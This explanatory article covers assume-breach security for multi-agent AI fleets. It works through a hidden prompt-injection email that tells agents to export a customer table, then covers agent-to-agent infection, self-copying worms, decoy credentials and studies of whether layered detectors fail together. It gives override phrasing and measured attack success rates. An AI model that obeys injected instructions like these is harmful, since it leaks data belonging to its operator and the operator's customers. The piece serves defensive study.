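# Assume-breach design for multi-agent systems: layered detectors, decoys and the failure of a single layer

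## What it means to assume that an agent is already compromised

In assume-breach design, a computer security approach, the designer assumes that an attacker already controls part of the system and works out how the rest can limit the harm. The approach developed around company and government networks. Engineers now also apply it to agent fleets, which are groups of AI agents that share tools, data or messages and have a single operator.

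Assume-breach design starts from the premise that one of the system's agents is already following an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's. The usual response is to place defenses at several levels of the system, along with decoys that only an intruder should touch, in the hope that one failure does not become a disaster. Security researchers disagree about how much protection this provides.

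### A fleet of four agents

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, define an AI agent as software that uses artificial intelligence to complete a user's tasks autonomously. The agents discussed here are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model can open a database or send an email only by writing a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Many agents make these calls under a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol similarly standardises messages between agents.

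Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect each other through direct messages or by changing a shared environment. He adds that such agents often communicate in free-form language, whereas older distributed software used rigid interfaces. Free-form language makes a fleet flexible, but it also means that any message can carry an instruction.

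A company might use four agents to handle customer mail. The reader summarizes each incoming email, and the planner turns the summary into a list of steps. The tool agent carries out the steps, using its credentials for the customer database and outgoing email. The reviewer approves the proposed actions or sends them back. A complaint about an invoice arrives with an extra paragraph below the signature, written in white text on a white background. It contains instructions to export the customer table and send it to an address outside the company, supposedly to resolve the request.

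Whether the customer table leaves the company depends on what four language models and the software around them do next. So far, no password has leaked and nobody has broken into anything.

### How the instruction takes hold

The white paragraph is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection the attacker types the malicious instruction into the agent's input. In an indirect one the attacker plants it in material that the agent will read in the course of its work, and the agent then follows it as if its user had given it. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, list web pages, emails, documents and databases as carriers, with invisible text and metadata fields among the hiding places. An instruction in a database can lie dormant until some agent happens to retrieve it. (All three authors work for Preamble, a company that develops defences against these attacks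 and claims to have discovered prompt injection in 2022.)

The attack works because a language model receives everything as text. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the body of the email arrive in much the same form, and the model has to infer which parts are commands and which are only information. McHugh and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yi and co-workers in which every model was vulnerable, and text attacks succeeded more often against the more capable models. According to Yi's group, the models were vulnerable because they could not reliably tell background information from instructions and lacked any awareness that they should not follow instructions in outside material.

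Qiao and colleagues tested a simple version of the attack on an agent they built to fetch web pages. They put an invisible line into one page telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, then asked it to summarise the page. They ran each test 50 times. With no safeguard, the hidden line changed the agent's behaviour in 90% of trials and its assumed role in 98%. Adding prohibitions to the agent's own instructions did almost nothing to stop the attack, which still succeeded in 100% of trials for behaviour and 94% for role. A general warning to expect attacks lowered both figures to 64%. Combining the prohibitions with a prescribed step for how to respond lowered them to 4% for behaviour and 0% for role.

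The study mostly used small or older models and a crude attack phrase, so its percentages are a poor guide to how a frontier model of 2026 would behave. The differences between the safeguards are more informative. Changing the wording of the agent's instructions moved the outcome from near-certain failure to near-certain success, and an operator could hardly have predicted which wording would work.

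### How one compromised agent reaches the others

Suppose the white paragraph deceives the reader agent. Its summary now states that a customer disputes an invoice and that resolving the dispute requires exporting the customer table to a given address. The planner receives only this summary, from another agent in its own fleet, without the white letters, odd placement and unknown sender that made the request suspicious.

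Lee and Tiwari, as summarised by McHugh and colleagues, call this kind of spread "prompt infection". In its full form, the malicious text also orders the agent to copy it into the next message, so a weakness in one agent becomes a failure of the whole system. Qiao and colleagues note that A2A requires no central coordinator and that A2A frameworks lack a validation system, which makes such spread hard to detect.

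It does not happen every time, though. In one of their experiments, three agents shared a group chat and one held a secret. Prompt injection mostly failed to extract the secret, and the one time it leaked, the other two agents did not repeat it. Results were more mixed in a hierarchy, where a root agent delegated work to specialised sub-agents. Telling the agent with the secret to ignore confidentiality failed in all five attempts, but repeating the demand up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. Asking plainly for a protected configuration file succeeded in two of five attempts, and adding that the file was perfectly safe to read succeeded in all five. Five attempts is very few, and the attacker typed the request openly instead of hiding it in a document. But the last result is relevant to the invoice email, because a false reassurance can evidently still work after one agent delegates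 the request to another.

The instruction can also spread more slowly, through shared memory. If the reader stores its summaries where other agents can search them, it also stores the malicious request, and an agent working on a different case next week may retrieve it. Cohen and colleagues built an experimental worm, Morris-II, on this principle. According to McHugh and colleagues, the worm exploits systems that look up stored documents before they write. The malicious prompt hijacks an email agent and copies itself into the messages the agent sends, without any action by a user.

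Shared credentials extend what the instruction can reach. The database cannot distinguish a query that serves the customer from one that serves the attacker, because both arrive under the same valid account. If all four agents use that account, a hijacked reader with access to the tools can skip the planner and the tool agent. *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes theft of privilege, where an attacker gains access rights he did not have, from abuse of privilege, where he misuses operations that are already authorised. The invoice email requires only abuse of privilege, because the tool agent may already query the database and send mail, and the attack consists of combining the two in the wrong way.

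Schroeder de Witt argues that securing agents one at a time cannot deal with every threat to a group of them, because a coordinated attack may look harmless at each point. For example, summarising a complaint, running a query and sending an attachment are all routine tasks.

A compromise does not have to begin with an email. Qiao and colleagues also had a model choose which agent should book plane tickets, based on descriptions the candidate agents supplied. When they added a copy of the ticketing agent whose description repeated the same text three times, the model picked the copy in 89.6% of cases on average. An attacker could use this method to get a rogue agent into a fleet without hijacking an existing one. A designer who assumes breach does not have to predict which route the attacker will take.

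### Where the premise comes from

The idea behind assume-breach design is older than the term. In the 1980s, a few engineers who studied fault tolerance, or how a system can keep working when some of its parts break, began to treat break-ins as another kind of fault. The resulting approach is called intrusion tolerance. Veríssimo and colleagues, who worked on a European research project called MAFTIA, summarized it. The designer accepts that the system will remain vulnerable to some extent and that some attacks on its components will succeed, and makes sure that the system as a whole still stays secure and operational.

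Veríssimo and colleagues also broke a security incident into steps, which fit the invoice email well. The hidden paragraph is the attack, and the model's inability to separate data from commands is the vulnerability. An attack that exploits a vulnerability produces an intrusion, which here is a reader that follows the attacker's instructions. The intrusion leaves an error in the state of the system, such as a plan with an export step in it. A security failure follows only if nothing deals with the error before its effects reach the outside world. Intrusion tolerance is meant to deal with the error before that happens, and Veríssimo and colleagues present it as an addition to prevention, not a replacement.

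The premise reached a wider public in December 2010, shortly after WikiLeaks began to publish American diplomatic cables. Debora Plunkett, who headed the US National Security Agency (NSA) directorate that protects national security information, told a conference that the agency had to design its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported; eWeek dates the remark to 16 December. In a longer version of the quotation, printed by Securosis, she adds that the agency must assume that all the components of its system are unsafe. This second assumption is harder for a fleet of agents, because it applies to the reviewer too.

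Microsoft did much to establish the phrase "assume breach". Its *Red Teaming* (2014), a post announcing a white paper, described an "Assume Breach strategy" for the company's cloud services and said the practices behind it had been in place for many years. The strategy relied on a red team, a group of security staff who simulated break-ins to test whether the company would notice an intrusion and how well it would respond. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, suggested that organisations consider what they would gain by spending more on detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable assets, rather than on trying to prevent attacks. Neither post reports how many real intrusions the strategy caught. Microsoft (2019) tied the posture to defence in depth, the practice of keeping several kinds of control so that if one area fails, controls elsewhere compensate.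 The case for layered detectors in agent fleets rests on a similar hope, that other layers will catch what one detector misses.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most detailed official treatment. It describes principles for making access decisions on "a network viewed as compromised". It traces these principles to a US defence project called "black core", to the Jericho Forum's work of 2004 on the limits of a single static defence, and to John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester who coined the term "zero trust". Under the older model, defenders secured the network's perimeter and trusted whoever was inside. Once attackers got past the perimeter, they could move unhindered from one machine to the next.

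Zero trust replaces a single check at the network perimeter with many smaller checks. A policy decision point decides whether a user or program may access a resource, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection. Approval for one resource does not carry over to another. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind a checkpoint to an airport terminal, where everyone who has passed screening is trusted. They call this area the implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, because the checkpoint cannot apply further policy to what happens inside it.

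If a fleet has a mail filter at the front but no checks between its agents, then once the invoice email passes the filter, the planner trusts the reader and the tool agent trusts the planner. NIST's principles would require separate decisions on the database query and the outgoing email, whichever agent asked. Rose and colleagues include applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that must pass these checks, but they wrote before language-model agents existed in their present form. A valid identity also does not show whose instructions an agent is following.

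### From honeypots to honeywords

A designer who expects intruders inside the system can also plant decoys, such as a honeypot, which is a machine or service that exists to attract attackers. Veríssimo and colleagues mention that a system can deploy honeypots after an intrusion to gather information about the intruder and help diagnose the attack.

A honeytoken is a decoy made of a single piece of data. Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with formalising the concept and lists Spitzner's four categories: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. A fake credential used this way is also called a "canary credential". A honeytoken has no legitimate use, so any use of it signals an intrusion. It can still work after it is stolen. If an attacker copies a fake key and tries it from their own machine a month later,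 the attempt raises the alarm.

Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest applied the idea to stolen password files in 2013. Their scheme stores several passwords for each account, one real and the rest decoys called honeywords. A thief who cracks the file cannot tell which password is real, and trying to log in with a honeyword alerts the server. With nineteen equally convincing decoys per account, a thief who picks at random triggers the alert 95% of the time.

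The calculation assumes that the decoys are "equally convincing". Weinberg complains that existing tools produce tokens from templates, with generic names that a careful attacker will recognise. In his tests, simulated scanners had an average 39% chance of flagging a template-made token, against 13% for a token he had tailored to a particular organisation. He wrote the scanners himself, so the gap is better evidence that tailoring can matter than of how real attackers behave.

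In the four-agent fleet, a decoy might be a fake table of premium customers in the database, or a honeytool, which is a fake entry in the tool agent's list of tools. The logic carries over to agents only if an uncompromised agent leaves the decoy alone. A human employee has no reason to open a fake table, but an agent that tries out whatever tools it can see might use a honeytool without being compromised.

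### Misses, alarms and the disputed question

A layer is one protective mechanism at one level of the system, such as a filter on incoming mail, a check on messages between agents, a check on tool calls or a network rule. A detector is a layer that raises an alarm or returns a verdict, whether or not it also blocks the activity. Veríssimo and colleagues point out that a detector needs an independent reference to compare activity against, and they list several. For the invoice email, these would be a profile of normal activity (complaints rarely call for a full export), a profile of known attacks (hidden text), a security policy rule (customer data stays inside the company) and the behaviour of comparable components.

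A miss is a harmful action that a given layer fails to stop, and a joint miss is one that every layer fails to stop. A false alarm is an alarm or block on a legitimate action, as when the company's outside auditor really has asked for the customer table. The number of joint misses depends on how much the layers' misses overlap, as well as on how many each layer has. Suppose two layers each miss 10 attacks out of 100. The number that get past both can range from 0, if they miss different attacks, to 10, if they miss the same ones. In the latter case, the second layer adds expense and false alarms without stopping any more attacks.

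Discussions of layered defence often conflate prevention, detection and containment. Prevention stops the hidden paragraph from hijacking the agent, for instance by stripping invisible text from incoming mail. Detection means noticing that something has gone wrong. Containment limits what a hijacked agent can do, for example by letting the tool agent fetch only one customer record at a time or send mail only to addresses already on file. A detector can work perfectly and still not prevent the harm if its alarm reaches a human ten minutes after the email has gone out.

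Assume breach also calls for recovery, which depends heavily on the kind of harm. Veríssimo and colleagues describe roll-back, in which the system returns to a saved earlier state. This can restore a customer table that an attacker has deleted, but it doesn't help if the attacker has copied the table.

Defenders of layering argue that when one layer fails, another will stop the harm, provided that it fails for different reasons. Sceptics reply that a trick that fools the agent that reads the input may well fool the planner, the reviewer and any detector built on a similar model. Others would rely first on an enforced boundary, a limit that ordinary software applies outside the model and that no wording in an email can override. Veríssimo and colleagues raised the problem of shared failures in 2004, warning that calculations that work for accidental faults become risky against a malicious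 opponent, because an attacker can cause several supposedly independent components to fail together.

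## The case that independent layers make one failure survivable

Supporters of layered defence accept that every detector misses some attacks. In an account of how they contain the company's agents, Anthropic's engineers write that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". Supporters argue that an operator can arrange several imperfect layers so that an attack must get past all of them to do serious harm, and that few attacks will.

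Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives a full statement of this view. The survey covers 116 papers and divides an agent system into seven levels that an attacker can target: the underlying model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, its coordination with other agents, the outside software it depends on, and governance, meaning the logs and rules that let people hold the system to account. Chu concludes that no defence at one level is enough, and asks for "multiple independent controls at different layers, each covering the failure modes of the others". The minimum for a system in production is:

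- a safety-trained model, with a filter on what its tools return;
- access control on memory, with a record of who wrote each entry;
- sandboxes for tools (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) and authentication of the servers that supply them;
- signed messages between agents, with monitoring for suspicious patterns across their behaviour;
- complete logs of actions, with mandatory human review of irreversible ones.

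Practitioners have arrived at similar designs. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote guidance for companies that already run agents. AWS's *Agentic security* introduces the guidance as a chapter of a 2026 eBook, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises it. Their stack has content filters, a policy check on every tool call, human checkpoints, behavioural monitoring, protected backups and automatic containment. Unlike Chu, who counts the model's safety training as part of the first layer, Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control".

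Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a guide for businesses, which starts from the assume-breach premise and calls for cryptographic identities, permissions limited to each task, protected memory and a response as fast as an automated attacker. The guide sorts its controls into three tiers by an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a Substack review, dismissed the white paper as a commercial because it names no authors or sources. AWS and Anthropic both sell products in this area, which is a reason to give more weight to the two academic studies discussed below.

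### Following the invoice email through the stack

Suppose the company with the four mail-handling agents installs such a stack. The complaint with the white paragraph arrives as before, with a request to send the customer table to an outside address.

An input classifier checks the email before the reader agent reads it. It has the raw message, so it can flag text coloured to match its background, or sentences that give orders where a complaint would describe a problem. It has no information about what the agents will do later. Chu notes that filters like this work on wording and cannot detect hostile meaning in innocent language, so a polite request to forward the customer list to an auditor might pass. A miss at this point has done no harm yet, because no agent has acted and deleting the email would still stop the attack.

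If the reader obeys the hidden paragraph, a second check examines its summary on the way to the planner. This check can flag an instruction in what should be a summary of a complaint, or a message to an agent the reader does not normally contact. It can't flag the white lettering, because the summary doesn't preserve it. A cryptographic signature doesn't help much either, because the reader did write the summary. As Chu puts it, signing stops impersonation but not messages from a compromised agent. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), the study of self-copying injections, tested a simple defence called LLM Tagging alongside older ones and found that none was sufficient alone. If the message check misses the attack, the planner ends up with a bad plan. The company can still discard the plan, but it must also find and delete any copy of the summary in shared memory.

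The tool agent then proposes two calls, one to export the table and one to email it, and a tool gate checks each before it runs. Rittenhouse and Johnson regard default-deny as the most critical pattern in agent security. It blocks every call that no rule expressly permits. A rule might limit exports to one customer at a time, or outgoing mail to addresses already on file. Where the rules leave room for judgement, an LLM judge can compare the call with the original task and assess whether resolving a disputed invoice requires a full export.

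A gate that checks calls one by one can still pass a harmful combination of permitted steps, which Chu calls semantic privilege escalation. For example, an agent could fetch customer records one at a time until it has the whole table. The gate also cannot check what a tool does after the tool accepts a call. In the Postmark incident, which Chu recounts, a compromised tool server blind-copied outgoing emails to an attacker for an extended period. Human approval is a weak safeguard if people see too many requests, and Anthropic found that its users approved about 93% of permission prompts. If the gate allows the export but blocks the email, the data stays within the company and staff can delete the copy.

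Decoys may raise an alarm between the export and the email. A hijacked agent that explores the database might open the fake table of premium customers. But the white paragraph directs the agent to the real table, and an agent that goes straight there never touches the fake one. The company can also plant invented customers in the real table, with email addresses that it monitors. A message to one of them proves the theft, but only after it has happened. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Even a decoy file designed to report back may send nothing if the thief reads it offline, as Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024) point out in *WiP*, a work-in-progress paper on decoys at the network, host and data level.

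Sensors in the operating system and the network record events such as a process starting, a large file appearing, or a connection opening to an unfamiliar address. They can catch a tool that does more than it was called to do, but they don't record the reason for the activity. Abrams (2026), in *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that monitoring on individual machines is likely to miss a manipulated agent, because the agent uses trusted programs and valid credentials and runs no malware. (Abrams works for Akamai, which sells network segmentation as the remedy.) If the sensors miss the outgoing email with the customer table, the company can change any passwords or keys in the table, but it cannot recall the names and addresses.

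The last layer is revocation and restoration. Rittenhouse and Johnson want containment to act in four places at once: revoke credentials and suspend sessions; block outgoing traffic; disable tools and freeze the agent's state; and restrict data while increasing logging. This stops further queries but comes too late for any that have finished. They also want backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach, so that a hijacked agent that deletes the customer table cannot delete its backup. Their design keeps every prompt, tool call and response in logs that nobody can alter, so investigators can work out which other cases drew on the poisoned summary.

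### Miss rates multiply if errors are independent

Suppose one detector misses 13.4% of attacks and another misses 10.5%. Of 1,000 hostile emails, 134 get past the first. If the detectors miss attacks independently, the second will miss 10.5% of those 134, or about 14. Together they miss about 1.4% of attacks (0.134 × 0.105), even though neither is especially good alone.

The 10.5% applies to those 134 emails only if the errors are independent, and critics of layering think that misses usually overlap more than independence would predict. Supporters recognize that layers may not be fully independent. Chu recommends running agents on models from different families, because malicious text that works on one may not work on another. Landsborough and colleagues plan to estimate how likely a decoy is to work on an attacker who has already encountered a different one.

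Repeated attempts weaken the result even when the detectors are independent. An attacker sending varied emails needs about 7 for an even chance of getting one past the better detector alone, and about 49 for the same chance against both. That is an improvement, but Abrams relays a test from Anthropic's guide for whether a barrier makes an attack impossible or only tedious, since an automated attacker has unlimited patience and pays almost nothing per attempt. By that test, having to send 49 emails only makes the attack tedious. The defender's best answer is that failed attempts also raise alarms, which someone can act on before the attacker succeeds.

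Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a layered defence on a whole group of agents in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, presented at the AIWILD workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, in which an orchestrator assigns work to agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They attacked it through 14 routes, using 50 malicious texts for each. The routes fall into four categories: direct injection by the user, indirect injection through tool outputs, injection through messages between agents, and cascading attacks that exploit the orchestrator's coordination of the other agents. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

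When only instructions in their prompts protected the agents, 31.2% of the attacks succeeded. Paul and Nandy then added four defences. Every message between agents carried a signature and a record of its origins. A sanitiser at each agent's boundary checked the format and length of messages and used a small classifier to detect instructions. Each agent could use only the tools its role required. A monitoring agent compared the traffic between agents with the expected pattern. With all four defences in place, the success rate fell to 4.2%.

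The study reports results for each defence separately and for the full stack, so they can be used to test roughly whether the defences fail independently. In the indirect category, for example, sanitisation cut the attack success rate from 43% to 9.5%, so it missed about 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If the four defences failed independently, the success rate against the full stack would be the baseline rate multiplied by the share of attacks each defence missed.

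| Category of attack | Prompts only | Best single defence | Expected if independent | All four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19% | 8.4% (sanitisation) | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Indirect | 43% | 9.5% (sanitisation) | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Cascading | 28% | 4.5% (monitoring) | 1.3% | 3.4% |

In three categories the full stack did better than independence predicts. In the cascading category it did worse, and adding the other three defences to monitoring improved the result by only about one percentage point. With 150 or 200 malicious texts per category, each of these gaps amounts to only a few attacks, so the table neither confirms nor refutes independence. In every category, one defence provided most of the protection. The measured figures for the four categories, weighted by the number of routes, average 3.2%, not the 4.2% the paper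 reports.

The study's design limits what an operator can infer from it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old by 2026, and each reported rate is the highest among the three models. When malicious texts failed in early rounds, Paul and Nandy revised them to beat the prompt instructions, not the four new defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts may do better, and cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

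The result for signing is harder to apply to assume-breach design. Signing cut injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%, and the rationale is that injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But the hijacked reader in the invoice example doesn't need to forge one, because it signs its summary with its own valid key. The record of origins might still help by showing the planner that the summary is based on an outside email, but the study doesn't separate the effect of that record from that of the signature.

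Adding layers also adds false alarms. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of legitimate content. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 30% of workflows with 15 messages would contain at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy don't report a false-alarm rate for the full stack. Chu finds this omission common and notes that a defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour would be impractical.

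### Different layers have different evidence

The second argument for layering, which does not depend on chance, is that each layer checks different evidence. A mail filter checks the hidden text, a tool gate the name of the table, and a network sensor the destination of the traffic, so an attacker who disguises one of these has not disguised the others.

Chu makes this argument formally. If a defence reads only one kind of data, such as the text that tools return, and an attack's payload exists only in another kind, such as the numerical vectors in a memory store, then the payload changes nothing the defence reads, and the defence gives the same verdict with or without the attack. Chu infers that a rational attacker will target whichever level has no defence, and that every level therefore needs one.

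The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. It holds for payloads that stay within one level. The invoice instruction appears in the email, then in the summary, then in the values of a tool call, so more than one layer may be able to catch it. Where the proposition does hold, it is a problem for the multiplication argument. A layer that cannot detect an attack has a miss rate of 100% for it, so adding that layer doesn't lower the combined miss rate. In a stack of five layers, only one may be able to catch a particular attack. The operator therefore needs several layers that work from different evidence and can each catch the same attack, which is a stricter requirement than having a defence at every level.

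Chu's survey suggests that published defences have gaps. It combines the seven levels with four time spans, from attacks that take effect at once to those that lie dormant or build up gradually. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain. Even for ordinary indirect prompt injection, which has many defences, Chu prescribes four controls together: separation of instructions from data, a filter on tool outputs, a tool sandbox and human confirmation of irreversible actions. There is still a risk that an agent saves an instruction to memory and acts on it in a later session.

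Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, tested the effect of combining evidence from different levels. Their motivating example resembles the invoice email. A malicious instruction in an outside email leads a planning agent to have one agent fetch staff addresses from a database and another message them. Each event looks legitimate, and the attack becomes visible only when someone connects the events.

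Their system, AScope, records the agents' messages and tool calls, along with the process, file and network events that the operating system's kernel handles. It matches the two records by time and identity and joins them into a single graph. A language model then picks out sensitive items, such as credentials and personal data, and AScope scores each event by how sensitive its contents are, what kind of operation it is and whether its destination is trusted. It adds up the scores along each chain of dependent events, giving earlier events less weight, and sends the highest-scoring chains to a supervisor model. The supervisor checks whether the actions fit the user's task, whether sensitive data reached an untrusted destination, and whether control passed to a more privileged component without authorisation.

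Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten attack scenarios of their own, marking the correct answers by hand. It identified 55 of the 72 malicious elements (agents, processes, files and network addresses) and wrongly flagged two, for an F1 score of 85.3%. F1 combines the accuracy of the alarms with the share of targets found. AScope did less well at reconstructing complete attack paths, recovering 13 of 23 with three false ones, for an F1 score of 66.7%. But it recovered at least one path in every scenario, so none of the ten attacks went entirely unnoticed. The same supervising model, working under the same policy on the raw logs without the graph, scored 21.9%, so most of the improvement came from connecting evidence that was already in the logs.

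The benefit was absent when AScope had only the agents' own traces to work with. Cai and colleagues compared it with AlignmentCheck, an existing detector, on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, giving both the same evidence and the same auditing model. Both caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks and missed the same four. Running AScope alongside AlignmentCheck would have caught no more of them and added 46 false alarms. Every run contained an injection attempt, so these false alarms flagged attempts that had failed, which an operator might well want to know about.

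AScope's success is also in tension with the call for independent controls. It works because it brings together evidence from several levels for one supervisor model to judge. If the supervisor is wrong, more sensors do not help. An operator who wants both combined evidence and independent layers would have to let some layers, such as the rule on outgoing addresses, block on their own while also sending their records to a common analysis.

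### A later layer can act before the harm is complete

Finally, the white paragraph does no damage until the email with the attachment leaves. An alarm at any earlier step, such as when the paragraph arrives or when the reader summarises it, is useful if something stops the fleet before the email is sent. One layer can therefore fail completely and still leave time for another to prevent the loss.

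The time a defence takes depends on the system. Paul and Nandy's workflows took 4.8 seconds on average before they added the defences. Signing added 3 milliseconds per message and sanitisation 12, or 225 milliseconds over a workflow with 15 messages, which is short enough for every message to wait for both. The monitoring agent runs in parallel, so it doesn't delay messages, but a fast attack may finish before it reports. AScope is much slower, taking between 52 and 197 seconds, depending on the model, to analyse one scenario of about 2,000 log entries. Even in 52 seconds, more than ten workflows like Paul and Nandy's could run one after another. As built, AScope is better suited to limiting a long attack, or working out what happened, than to stopping a single email.

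Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring the delay directly in "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Help Net Security points out that the metric counts minutes although agents act in milliseconds. Rittenhouse and Johnson's answer is a circuit breaker that suspends an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. Abrams draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's guide. In a paper on enterprise agent security, OpenAI likewise wants companies to enforce limits before harm occurs.

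Automatic suspension makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one halts legitimate work instead of adding to someone's queue. It also depends on thresholds that take time to set. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the detection rules. Operators who follow the advice to start with the riskiest agents therefore run those agents for a month with an untuned detector, which leaves the stack with one fewer working layer than designed.

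An operator can also delay the harmful step. Holding any email with a large attachment to a new address for five minutes would give even AScope time to finish, though it would also slightly delay legitimate mail. In the same fleet, the operator can respond to sabotage much more slowly, since staff who discover a deleted table the next morning can still restore it from the protected backup.

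## The case that stacked detectors fail together

Multiplying two detectors' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. Sceptics of layering think such independence is rare, so an operator can learn little about how much gets through by counting layers. Their argument comes from reliability engineering, the study of how often systems fail and why. Researchers in that field tested the independence assumption on ordinary software in the 1980s and found that it did not hold.

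### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several programmers each write a version of a program from the same specification. The system runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two given versions will both fail on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were instructed not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million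 random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases, about a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

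The programmers made the same mistakes separately. One step was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities.

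The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile with more versions. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused them of inaccuracies. The finding that separate authors did not produce independent errors carries over to AI detectors, but the factor of ten does not, because AI detectors miss far more than one case in a hundred.

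### Hard cases are enough

In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. For each input, they considered the share of all possible programmers whose program would get it wrong, which later researchers call the input's difficulty.

Suppose the difficulty of an input, d, is the probability that a programmer picked at random will get it wrong. Two programmers picked at random will both get it wrong with probability d². The probability that both fail on the next input is therefore the average of d² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. If their failures were independent, it would be only the square of the average. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so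 independently written programs will then on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with the two conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but they land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

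Detectors share more misses than independence would predict, and the gap grows when attacks vary more in difficulty. Suppose a company receives 1,000 hostile emails. In 900 the hidden instruction is crude, and each of two detectors misses 5% of these. The other 100 disguise it as a routine request, and each detector misses 55% of them. Each detector therefore misses 100 emails, or 10% of the total. The only link between the detectors is that the same emails are hard for both, yet they both miss about 2 of the crude emails and 30 of the disguised ones, or roughly 32 in all. If their errors were independent across the whole batch, they would both miss only about 10.

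In Eckhardt and Lee's example, the average program fails on one input in 5,000, and the designer wants a majority vote to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen with the spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. They had to invent the spread because nobody had measured one.

They also found that extra versions can make a majority vote worse. If more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, a larger panel is more likely to vote for the wrong answer. The same would apply to a panel of LLM judges that blocks an action only when most of them object. It does not apply to a stack in which any single layer can block, because an extra layer can only reduce misses.

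### When the common cause is an attacker

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) asked how these results apply when a program's inputs come from someone trying to make it fail rather than from radar reflections. Some security engineers objected to using probability at all because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini answered that the defender still does not know which attack will come next, and that probability is the way to deal with that uncertainty.

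They took two intrusion detectors as their example, each with its own chance of missing each possible attack, and assumed that the two fail independently on any specific attack. Even so, the chance that both miss the next attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss chances across attacks, which measures how far attacks that are hard for one are also hard for the other. The covariance can be positive, zero or negative. In some experiments on software, it was much larger than the product.

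Copies of a defence also add little protection against an attacker who finds a flaw they all share. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's thirteen root servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates names into addresses. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, breaking into all thirteen takes about thirteen times the effort of breaking into one. But if they all run software with the same back door, breaking into all thirteen takes little more work than breaking into one.

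### A formula for two layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate for two layers that check the same input. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and r is the correlation of their errors, then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

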